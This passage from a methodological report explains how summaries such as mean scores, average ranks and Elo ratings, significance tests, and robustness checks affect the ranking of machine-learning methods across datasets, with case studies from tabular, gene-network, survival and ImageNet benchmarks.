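The mean score is the plain average over datasets, so one point counts the same on each. This makes no sense if one dataset measures errors in dollars and another in days, because the larger numbers decide the result. Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that even when all the scores are accuracies, one outstanding result can make up for poor results on the other datasets. Demšar accepts averages for related problems, such as records on one disease from several institutions. The hospital comparison qualifies because one point of error means one misjudged patient in a hundred at every hospital.

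Two other summaries use proportions. To calculate relative error, as in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the researcher divides each error by a reference method's error on the same dataset and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. This assumes that halving an error is worth as much at 0.4% as at 40%. The choice of reference method cancels out when two methods are compared, but a single error of zero makes the whole product zero, so one easy dataset can decide the ranking. Improvability, which TabArena uses as its second measure, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the method's own. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives it for one dataset as

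$$\frac{e - e_{\text{best}}}{e}\times 100\%$$

and the leaderboard averages it over datasets. A normalised score also measures each method against its rivals. A common version sets the best score on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0, which treats the gap between best and worst as equally important everywhere.

The remaining summaries use only the order of the methods. Average rank, as in the TabZilla rerun, is a method's mean position over the datasets, with 1 as the best. The share of wins is the proportion of rivals that a method beats, averaged over datasets. An Elo-type rating treats each dataset as a set of matches between pairs of methods and fits ratings that predict who wins. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, shows that the share of wins $W$ among $k$ methods follows directly from the average rank $\bar R$:

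$$W = 1 - \frac{\bar R - 1}{k-1}$$

It reports that Elo-type ratings also put the methods in the same order. If every method has a result on every dataset, a leaderboard that lists all three measures therefore gives the same ranking on three scales. None of the three accounts for how much better one method is than another, so *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of ways to correct predicted probabilities, also reports average improvements. It notes that these averages give more influence to experiments with a large initial error.

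### Adding two rivals

Suppose methods A and B have these accuracies on three datasets, and a researcher later adds C and D:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

A has the higher mean, but B wins on two of the three datasets. The summaries disagree from the start, and some of them change when C and D arrive:

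| Summary | A and B only | With C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A 0.82, B 0.71 | Unchanged |
| Relative error | A's is 51% of B's | Unchanged |
| Improvability (lower is better) | A 2.8%, B 29.2% | Unchanged |
| Normalised score | A 0.33, B 0.67 | A 0.97, B 0.67 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | A 1.67, B 1.33 | A 1.67, B 2.00 |
| Share of wins | A 33%, B 67% | A 78%, B 67% |
| Elo-type rating | B ahead by 120 | A ahead by 77 |

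On dataset 1, C and D fall between A and B, which pushes B from second place to fourth. On the other two datasets, C and D finish behind both, so the ranks of A and B don't change. A's average rank therefore stays at 1.67 while B's goes from 1.33 to 2.00. A now ranks ahead of B, even though neither method's scores have changed and B still beats A on two of the three datasets.

One can defend the reversal because ranks ignore that A won by 35 points and B by only one point each time. Adding two methods that score between A and B on the dataset A won partly corrects for this, but the size of the correction depends on which methods happen to be included. Improvability depends less on that choice, because adding a method changes it only if that method becomes the best on some dataset.

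Researchers can cause such a shift unintentionally. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a paper that includes weaker variants of its new method. Suppose the new method and a rival each win on half the datasets, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If the researcher then adds three variants that always finish just behind the new method, the new method's average stays at 1.5, but the rival comes fifth wherever it loses, and its average worsens to 3.0.

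Leaderboards often contain groups of related entries. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calculates its Elo ratings against 68 entries, 67 of them from TabArena, which lists the default, tuned and combined versions of a method separately. A method's rating therefore depends partly on how many versions of each competing method are listed.

### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

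The order of A and B should depend only on results for A and B. Voting theorists call this requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet it together with a few other modest conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, carry the proof over to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

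1. No single task settles the outcome by itself.
2. A model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
3. The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each task.
4. The rule works for any combination of rankings.

The share of wins meets the first two conditions by design, and it fails the third, as the example with C and D shows.

Comparing each pair of models separately and counting which model wins on more tasks would satisfy the third condition, but it may not produce a ranking. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, which has nine tasks, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so every model loses to another.

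Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, and adding C and D didn't change the mean. But a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average. In the example, A has the higher mean only because of dataset 1.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much a ranking could shift under changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it is equivalent to giving the task less weight. For benchmarks that rank models by their share of wins, they took the top 20% of models and searched the other 80% for models whose addition would reorder them. They also measured diversity, which is 0 if the models rank identically on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

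More diverse benchmarks were less stable. SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, could have 12% of its model pairs reversed. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82 and could have 54% reversed. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use the share of wins. However, the fitted lines also include two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with a single repeated task and one with random scores.

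These are worst cases found by a computer search that could randomize up to 99% of a task's labels. To reverse the order of A's and B's means, the search would have to randomize more than 94% of the labels in dataset 1. When it could randomize at most half of each task's labels, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order. A researcher who picks varied datasets to support a broad claim should therefore expect the overall ranking to depend heavily on the weights, and should publish the score on each dataset.

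HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, first ranked models by their share of wins because its tests have different metrics, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). A 2025 version switched to the mean score because the share of wins depends on which models take part and can change with tiny differences in scores. One argument for the share of wins, from the same paper, is that a developer who trains a model specially for a few tests can raise its mean score enough to change the leaderboard, but the model must overtake rivals on many tests to raise its share of wins.

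### Testing two methods

A summary doesn't show whether one method's lead could be due to chance in the choice of datasets. The sample size for that question is the number of datasets. Thousands of patients or repeated runs make each score more reliable but don't increase that sample size.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods. The researcher takes the difference in score on each of the $N$ datasets, ranks the differences by size without regard to sign, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. The statistic $T$ is the smaller sum. For more than about 25 datasets,

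$$z = \frac{T - \tfrac14 N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

is approximately normal, and a value below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Tables give exact limits for smaller samples.

Demšar's worked example compares a decision-tree program with one tuned setting against the untuned version on 14 datasets. The tuned version wins on ten, loses on two and ties on two. In Wilcoxon's test, the rank sums are 93 and 12, and the smaller is well under the significance limit of 21. The sign test counts only wins, and the tuned version has 11 out of 14 after splitting the ties. That is just significant according to Demšar's table, but the exact two-sided probability is 0.057. The example shows that the sign test is much weaker than Wilcoxon's test, although it needs fewer assumptions. Wilcoxon's test requires that larger differences matter more, whichever dataset they come from, and that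 the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre.

For A and B above, the 35-point difference has rank 3 and the two one-point differences each have rank 1.5. The ranks of each method's wins add up to 3, so the test gives no evidence that either is better. With only three datasets, neither test could have reached significance at the 0.05 level. If one method wins on all $N$ datasets, both tests give their smallest possible two-sided probability, $2/2^N$, which is 0.0625 for five datasets and 0.031 for six. Significance at that level therefore requires at least six datasets, which is more than a typical paper uses.

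Some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on individual datasets. Demšar objects with a thought experiment in which one method beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, each time by an insignificant margin. Discarding the insignificant wins would leave no evidence, although luck could hardly explain 1,000 wins out of 1,000.

### Testing several methods

When researchers compare seven methods in pairs, they make 21 comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, which asks whether the average ranks $R_j$ of all $k$ methods differ more than chance would allow:

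$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If they do, a follow-up test looks for the pairs responsible. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ comes from a table and grows with the number of methods.

Four versions of the decision-tree program, tested on the same 14 datasets, had average ranks of 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test was significant, but no pair differed significantly under the Nemenyi test, because the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart and the limit was 1.25. If the researcher had planned only to compare each tuned version with the untuned one, there would have been three comparisons instead of six and the limit would have been 1.16. The best version would then have differed significantly from the untuned one. The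 researcher has to choose between these two analyses before seeing the ranks.

The Nemenyi test uses average ranks, so whether it finds a significant difference between two methods can depend on which other methods are included in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues construct a case in which A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by equal margins, so a test of the two alone finds no difference. When three more methods are added, the average ranks of A and B become 2.0 and 3.5, and the difference is significant under the Nemenyi test. The test can also miss a real difference. In a simulation, the sign test detected the better of two methods 94% of the time, while the average-rank test detected it only 4.6% of the time when three much stronger methods were included.

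This happens with real results too. The researchers compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, and varied which two other methods were included in the comparison. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other methods and insignificant with three. Wilcoxon's test, which uses only the two methods' own scores, gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time.

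They recommend running Wilcoxon's test or the sign test on each pair and correcting for the number of comparisons. Demšar describes a simple correction, Holm's procedure. For $m$ comparisons, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) also describes the Nemenyi test as usually too weak, and increasingly weak as more methods are compared.

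### Bayesian alternatives

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) object to all of these tests in *Time for a Change*. Demšar, who had recommended the tests ten years earlier, is a co-author. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were exactly equal. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the methods are equal. Two different methods are never exactly equal, so with enough data any difference becomes significant, however small. A non-significant result doesn't show that the methods are equivalent.

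They propose that the researcher first decide which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under one point of accuracy. Their Bayesian signed-rank test then works as follows:

1. Take the difference $z_i$ on each dataset and add one artificial difference of zero, with half the weight of a real one, as the prior assumption.
2. Draw random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Each draw represents one population from which the datasets could have come.
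3. For every pair of differences, check whether their average is above the margin $r$, within it or below −$r$, and add up the weights. For "above", the sum is

$$\theta = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\mathbf 1[z_i+z_j > 2r]$$

4. Repeat this 150,000 times and count how often each of the three outcomes comes out ahead.

The Bayesian test's results can differ sharply from those of Wilcoxon's test. For two nearly identical decision-tree programs on 54 datasets, Wilcoxon's p-value was below 0.001, while the Bayesian test gave an almost 100% probability that they are practically equivalent. In another comparison, Wilcoxon's p-value was 0.65, which allows no conclusion, while the Bayesian test gave a 96% probability of equivalence.

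The one-point margin is a judgement, and it would be far too wide for digit recognition at 99.87% accuracy. The Bayesian test also treats the datasets as a random sample, exactly as Wilcoxon's does. The tests in this report sample these units:

| Test | Compares | Unit of sampling | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Two trained models | Test example | Examples that only one model gets wrong |
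| Correlated t-test | Two methods on one dataset | Cross-validation result | Mean difference over its corrected error |
| Sign test | Two methods | Dataset | Number of wins |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Two methods | Dataset | Smaller sum of ranks |
| Friedman | Several methods | Dataset | Spread of the average ranks |
| Bayesian signed-rank | Two methods | Dataset | Probabilities of better, equivalent and worse |

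The correlated t-test corrects the common mistake of treating cross-validation results as independent. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 results from overlapping training sets. The usual correction multiplies the estimated variance of the mean by about 12, so the standard error is roughly 3.5 times what the ordinary t-test gives. The correction is a rule of thumb, because nobody can estimate the overlap's effect from the results themselves.

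### Noise within each dataset

Each score has to be reliable before any test across datasets. B had the better average rank because it led by one point on two datasets. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 0.80 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so both wins could be due to chance. Reversing them would change the average ranks but barely affect the mean accuracy.

Repeating the runs helps only if the repetitions are different enough. Bouthillier and colleagues, whose measurements of noise the first section described, derived what happens when a researcher tunes once and then repeats the training $k$ times. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$ and the repeated results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

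$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second term doesn't shrink as $k$ grows. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand repetitions are worth no more than two independent ones. The researchers found about the same when they changed only the random starting values, even on the problem where this worked best. Changing the data split and every other source of randomness except tuning worked much better, and on some problems 100 such runs were worth nearly 100 independent ones. The 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when tuning was repeated for each run.

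More repetitions can't replace more datasets, however. Suppose A's true lead over B varies between datasets with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 points, and one independent run measures it with a noise $\sigma$ of 1 point. The uncertainty of the average lead over $N$ datasets with $k$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k}{N}}$$

With twelve datasets, the uncertainty is 0.65 points with one run per dataset and 0.58 with ten. With 24 datasets and one run each, it is 0.46. If the claim covers only the twelve named hospitals, the variation between hospitals no longer adds to the uncertainty, and increasing the runs from one to ten reduces it from 0.29 to 0.09.

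Recent benchmarks build repetition into their design. According to *Position*, TabArena uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training split, and sets the number of repetitions separately for each dataset. *TabPFN-3* calculates 95% intervals for its Elo ratings by recalculating the ratings on 200 random resamples. *CalArena* resamples either whole datasets or single experiments. If several experiments share a dataset, resampling them individually treats related results as independent and usually makes the intervals too narrow.

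The hospital claim in the first section needs a stricter rule than any average because it is about a lead on each of the twelve datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues describe a suitable rule, proposed by Dror and colleagues in 2017, under which a method must improve significantly on every dataset after correcting for the number of tests. Unlike Wilcoxon's test, this rule works well with only a few datasets, but the correction becomes severe with many.

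### What a significant result leaves untouched

Significance tests across datasets assume that the datasets are independent draws from the population the claim is about. If method A beats method B on all six datasets, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.031. But if the six are successive releases from two programs, they are closer to a sample of two, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

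Statistical tests also can't detect biased selection of datasets. To study how the tests respond when one method is better than another, Demšar simulated such a difference by drawing sets of ten datasets from a pool of forty, making datasets that suited one method more likely to appear. The tests responded as they would to a better method, because scores alone can't distinguish a better method from a favorable selection of datasets.

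A significant lead also doesn't guarantee a win on the next dataset, as *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) warns. In "Time for a Change", a method called AODE beat naive Bayes over 54 datasets with a p-value of one in a million. It still did worse on eight of the datasets, and the two methods were less than one point apart on half of them.

A fault that affects every dataset makes the combined result look stronger. If a researcher gives the boosted trees ten tuning trials and method A a hundred at all twelve hospitals, A may well win at all twelve, and the sign test will give a p-value of 0.0005. Adding hospitals would lower the p-value further without correcting the unequal tuning. An unsuitable metric has the same effect. In the gene-perturbation dispute, the uninformative mean baseline had the best Pearson delta on all ten datasets, so the sign test would give a p-value of 0.002 in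 its favour.

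## Robustness checks and what each can establish

In a robustness check, the researcher reruns a comparison with one choice changed and sees whether the conclusion still holds. This can reveal that unequal tuning or an unsuitable metric produced the original scores, provided the researcher changes the choice that caused the problem. A significance test can't reveal this because it takes the scores as given.

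### What a pass is worth

A passed check counts against an error only if that error would probably have made the check fail. Suppose method A leads at the twelve hospitals, and a reader considers three explanations: A is better, A got more tuning trials, or the metric happens to favour A. Suppose also that a new metric would confirm the lead 90% of the time if A is better or got more tuning, but only 30% of the time if the original metric happened to favour A. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probabilities change as follows:

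| Explanation of A's lead | Before | After one new metric agrees | After two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| A got more tuning | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| The metric favours A | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Say the initial probability is 60% that A leads because it is better and 20% that it leads because of unequal tuning. However many metrics agree, the probability that A is better can't rise above 75%, which is 60/(60 + 20), because unequal tuning would make all of them agree too.

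The last column assumes that the two new metrics can fail independently. A metric that almost duplicates the original would agree 90% of the time under all three explanations, so it would leave the probabilities at 60%, 20% and 20%. Similarly, ten baselines tuned by one flawed procedure share its flaw, and two collections drawn from OpenML may contain the same faulty uploads.

*BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking of language models on six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the ranking in effect counted the same evidence twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro hardly changed the overall order, but the leading model fell to fourth place. Weighting the six benchmarks at random changed the winner in 38% of trials.

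The table lists seven common checks. The rest of this section looks at the evidence on how they work in practice.

| Check | Threat it tests | A pass supports | A failure supports | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second metric | The metric happens to suit one method | The lead holds for more than one kind of error | The claim holds only for the original metric | Faulty data or tuning, which distort both metrics |
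| Multi-family baselines | The rivals were weak | A beats the main known approaches | A leads only within its own family | One poor tuning procedure for all the baselines |
| Leaving datasets out | A few datasets decide the result | No small group of datasets produces the lead | The claim depends on those datasets | A bias that all the datasets share |
| Second repository or new data | The result is specific to one source | The lead extends to the new source | The lead is local, or the new data pose a different problem | Faults that both sources share |
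| Simulated data with a known answer | A good score doesn't mean a right answer | The method finds the answer when the simulation's assumptions hold | The method fails even in this artificial setting | Any feature of real data that the simulation lacks |
| Trivial and random references | The scores contain no information | The methods have learned something | The methods, the metric or the data are inadequate | A target leak, which helps every method beat the reference |
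| All reasonable combinations of choices | The researcher picked a favourable combination | The lead doesn't depend on the listed choices | Some of those choices decide the winner | Any choice that stayed fixed throughout |

### Reporting rank correlation and reversals

A check on several methods produces two rankings, and the researcher has to say how far they agree. With $k$ methods there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. If $D$ of them change order, the reversal rate $r$ and Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ (without ties) are

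$$r = \frac{D}{k(k-1)/2}, \qquad \tau = 1-2r$$

Identical rankings give $r = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, while unrelated ones give about 50% and 0. Suppose five methods have these results at the hospitals:

| Method | Error rate | Rank by error rate | Rank by AUC | Rank by cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 11.0% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 11.1% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neural network | 11.9% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
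| Logistic regression | 12.4% | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Hospital's risk score | 13.0% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Switching from error rate to either AUC or cost reverses 2 of the 10 pairs. Both checks therefore have a reversal rate of 20% and a $\tau$ of 0.6, but only AUC changes the winner. A paper should report the count ("2 of 10 pairs"), whether the winner changed, and the reversed pairs with their margins. Here, A and the boosted trees were only 0.1 points apart in error rate.

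*Benchmark^2* (2026), which rates benchmarks by how well they agree with others in the same field, treats an average $\tau$ above 0.7 as high and below 0.4 as low. These thresholds correspond to reversal rates of 15% and 30%. They are conventions, and a group of benchmarks that share a flaw could easily score above 0.7.

Some reversals in model rankings may be noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compared how different measures ranked 16 models that match images with text. Two of the measures ordered 31 of the 120 pairs of models differently, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.48. But the researchers could statistically distinguish the lead from zero under both measures in only 2 of those 31 pairs. The other 29 don't establish whether the measures agree or disagree, because the models may be too close to rank.

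### Leaving datasets out

Dropping one dataset at a time is a weaker check than it looks. If $g_j$ is A's lead on dataset $j$, removing that dataset reverses the average lead only if

$$g_j > \sum_i g_i$$

If A leads by an average of half a point across twelve hospitals, its leads add up to 6 points. Removing one hospital could reverse the result only if A leads there by more than 6 points. This check can reveal a single dominant dataset, but it will miss three moderately unusual ones, so the researcher should also drop groups of related datasets.

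*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes at companies, shows how to report a robustness check. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes. When the researchers excluded two changes at US banks, the correlation fell to 0.73, which still met a criterion they had set in advance.

Removing a large part of a benchmark's data reverses some model rankings, whichever part is removed. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) therefore uses matched random selections of questions as a control for its own selection, the half of each benchmark's questions that showed the least bias between families of language models. On four of five benchmarks, closely ranked models changed places more often under the least-biased selection than under the random ones.

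The number of datasets needed for a stable order depends on how close the methods are. Suppose A's lead over B varies between datasets with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A collection of $N$ independent datasets then puts the wrong method ahead with probability $p$, and two such collections disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt N}{\sigma}\right)$$

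and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mean lead of half a point and a standard deviation of 2 points, two collections of 16 datasets disagree about the winner 27% of the time, and two collections of 64 disagree 4% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, proves a related result for whole rankings. As collections grow, the expected disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the two methods that are hardest to tell apart.

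A few well-chosen datasets can sometimes closely reproduce the ranking from a large collection. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose subsets by the properties of the data, without looking at the methods' scores. With five of 112 time-series datasets, the ranking of 35 methods had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Random subsets did nearly as well. Averaged over subset sizes from 2 to 20, their correlation was about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best strategy. For recommender systems, careful selection did not improve the correlation over random subsets, and no strategy reliably reached 0.90 with 20 or fewer of the 30 datasets.

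A subset that preserves the overall order may still do badly at identifying the winner. On a collection of language tasks, the selection strategy with the best Spearman correlation did worse than random selection on mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the best entry ranks. All these tests use the full collection's ranking as the target, so a good subset also reproduces any bias in that collection.

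### Reversals in gene-network benchmarks

A gene regulatory network records which genes control which others. Prediction methods infer these links from single-cell data, and researchers score the predictions against a catalogue of known links. In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) took existing scores for six methods in kidney, lung and immune tissue and counted how often two methods changed order when one choice changed:

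| Choice changed | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate links count | 22 of 135 | 16.3% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% |
| Catalogue of known links | 34 of 106 | 32.1% |
| Rule for matching gene names | 0 of 165 | 0% |

When Kendiukhov shuffled the methods' scores at random, changing the candidate links reversed the order of 50% of the method pairs on average. The real rankings are therefore far from arbitrary, but a claim based on one catalogue is risky.

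The 135 comparisons are not independent. Kendiukhov compared six methods, which form 15 pairs, in three tissues and under three sets of candidate links. With three sets, a pair whose order changes within a tissue produces exactly two reversals, barring ties. The 22 reversals therefore come from 11 of the 45 combinations of pair and tissue, so about a quarter of the orderings depended on the candidate set. The published 95% interval of 11.0% to 23.4% treats all the comparisons as independent and is probably too narrow.

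The zero in the last row is weak evidence of the methods' general robustness. Changing the name-matching rule let the researchers score many more predictions, but it moved the average F1 score by only about 0.00004, which was unlikely to reverse a ranking.

The catalogues are harder to interpret. Some record links that experts found in the literature and others combine many kinds of evidence, so a method may do well on one kind of link and badly on another. If the ranking of two methods reverses between catalogues, both rankings may be right, and the claim that one method is "best at finding gene links" is too vague.

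Kendiukhov also tried to predict which pairs of methods would change order. If changes of setting have never moved the gap between two methods by more than a certain amount, only pairs with a smaller gap are at risk. On tissues not used to set this limit, the rule flagged 64% of the reversals, but only 24% of flagged pairs changed order. The rule can help decide which pairs to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

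### Simulated data with a known answer

Methods for estimating treatment effects predict how much a treatment would change a particular person's outcome. Researchers can't check these predictions directly, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. They therefore often use semi-simulated data, which combine real people's characteristics with computer-generated outcomes with and without the treatment.

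*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) tested whether method rankings from semi-simulated data hold on real data. The study scored up to 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets and 5 real ones. It used counterfactual metrics, which require each person's outcomes both with and without treatment, and observable metrics, which require only the outcome that occurred. One observable metric is the measured benefit of treatment among the 20% of people whom a method ranks highest.

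On semi-simulated data, the average $\tau$ was 0.355 among three observable ranking metrics (a reversal rate of about 32%) and 0.256 between these and the counterfactual metrics (about 37%). The difference is statistically significant but small, and nearly a third of the pairs were reversed even between metrics with the same purpose. The significance test overstates the evidence because 100 of the 111 datasets in this analysis are versions of one dataset on 747 people.

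The effect on which method won was larger. The method with the smallest error in individual effects ranked, on average, between 10th and 13th of 19 under the three observable ranking metrics, no better than a method picked at random.

Rankings also changed between semi-simulated and real data even when methods were ranked by the same observable metrics. None of the three best methods by counterfactual metrics on semi-simulated data were among the leaders by observable metrics on real data. Across both settings, the three best methods were general-purpose ones built on XGBoost. A paper without baselines from several model families would miss that these methods outperformed neural networks designed for treatment effects.

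Panagopoulos looked more closely at Criteo, an advertising dataset with nearly 14 million records, and a semi-simulated version with the same people and treatments. Some of the strong methods did well on both, but the best method was different. The test covered only six methods, without repeated runs. It also changed both the outcomes and the metrics, so it doesn't show which of the two changed the winner.

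A ranking from simulated data may still be correct even if it doesn't hold on real data. Researchers can't use real data to check whether a method found the true effect for each person, while a simulation can favor methods whose assumptions match the formula that generated its data. If a method does well in both settings, each result covers a weakness of the other. If the rankings conflict, the researcher should report both and say which one matches the intended use.

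### Running all the combinations

Changing one choice at a time misses ranking reversals that occur only when two choices change together. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore reanalyses a published benchmark under every combination of options for four choices. The benchmark used 18 datasets to compare 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. Nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways to fill in scores for failed runs and four ways to combine results gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings.

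Almost any method could reach almost any rank. Of the 13 methods, eight came first in at least one ranking, four others came as high as second, and the remaining one, Kaplan–Meier, came as high as third. Ten came last or tied for last at least once. Kaplan–Meier is a trivial reference that ignores all information about individual patients, so a combination of choices that ranks it third is a poor basis for judging the other methods.

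Nobody would try all 288 combinations to promote a method, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who changes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option looks best. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Most needed changes to no more than two choices.

The choice of metric and datasets affected the rankings most, and the treatment of failed runs affected them least. The integrated Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, while the C-index measures only how well a method orders patients by risk. Rankings by the C-index varied much less than those by the integrated Brier score when the other choices changed.

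These extremes show what selective reporting could achieve, but not how uncertain a typical result is. Many of the methods had similar scores, and ranks do not reflect the size of the differences. The full distribution of ranks is more informative. A method that used only clinical information, such as a patient's age, came first or second in about half of the rankings, so the benchmark still gives some evidence in favour of that method.

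The share of combinations in which a method ranks among the best two is not the probability that it is among the best two. If a researcher tries four ways of handling failed runs instead of one, and the choice hardly affects the scores, the number of agreeing combinations quadruples without any new evidence. Reporting the share separately for each metric and each selection of datasets is more useful. The researcher should also exclude combinations that no expert would defend, and state these exclusions before seeing which method ranks best in those combinations.

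The 288 rankings also share every choice that Nießl and colleagues did not vary, including tuning and data source. Similar instability occurs in other fields. *RankShift* (2026) cites an analysis in which, on every alignment benchmark tested, changing only the test configuration could reverse which AI model looked safer.

### New data for ImageNet

The strongest evidence that rankings can survive new data comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test images. They took new photographs of the same classes from Flickr, and workers labelled them under the original instructions. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their order hardly changed. New accuracy followed old accuracy almost along a line:

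$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

The newest models lost less accuracy than the older ones, but they should have lost the most if years of reusing the old test images had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

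On the new test, the leading model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first. Their accuracies on the original test were 82.9% and 82.5%, and the new test could measure accuracy only to within about one point. The replication therefore supports the broad ranking of the models, but it does not show which of two models with similar accuracy is better.

This check could not detect problems caused by what the old and new images had in common, such as their source, classes and labelling process. It also reused models already trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all of these in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet from images across the web, using 1,000 classes that ImageNet lacks. A program chose the images by their captions, with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known network designs on the new dataset from scratch.

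The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each design's relative gain over AlexNet, the oldest of the nine, was nearly the same as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect and could have tuned the designs until it appeared, so they fixed the tuning budget in advance and widened the search only if a design failed to train at all.

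Freiesleben and Zezulka cite evidence that model rankings on ImageNet stayed largely the same whether the metric allowed one guess, allowed five guesses or accepted several valid labels per image. But when experts supplied the additional labels, the gaps between models shrank. A check can therefore leave a ranking unchanged and still weaken a claim about how much better the newer models are.

### Why some rankings carry over

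Model rankings on ImageNet don't always carry over to practical problems. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tuned and tested 19 ImageNet models on each of six such problems, including identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, diseases in cassava leaves and damage in patients' eyes. Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the practical problem was only 0.05 to 0.44. A model 10 points better on ImageNet was typically about 3 points better at classifying proteins, 1 point better on the camera-trap images and no better on satellite images.

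On an easy problem, all good models may score close to the highest possible score. Such a limit can't fully explain the eye disease results, because the winning contest entry scored well above the researchers' best models, and extra data and image alterations improved the scores while newer designs did not.

These results conflict less with ImageNot than they seem to. Fang and colleagues also saw strong trends on the practical problems when they included all the models, from AlexNet to the newest. The trends weakened when they looked only at the better models, which are closer together in accuracy. ImageNot also covers a wide range, comparing nine designs spread over 28 points of ImageNet accuracy.

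With $N = 1$, the formula for two collections gives the probability that two datasets disagree about the winner. This is about 4% if A's average lead is twice as large as its variation between datasets, and 43% if the lead is half as large as the variation. Rankings therefore carry over from one dataset to another when methods differ mainly in general quality, but not when each method suits particular data.

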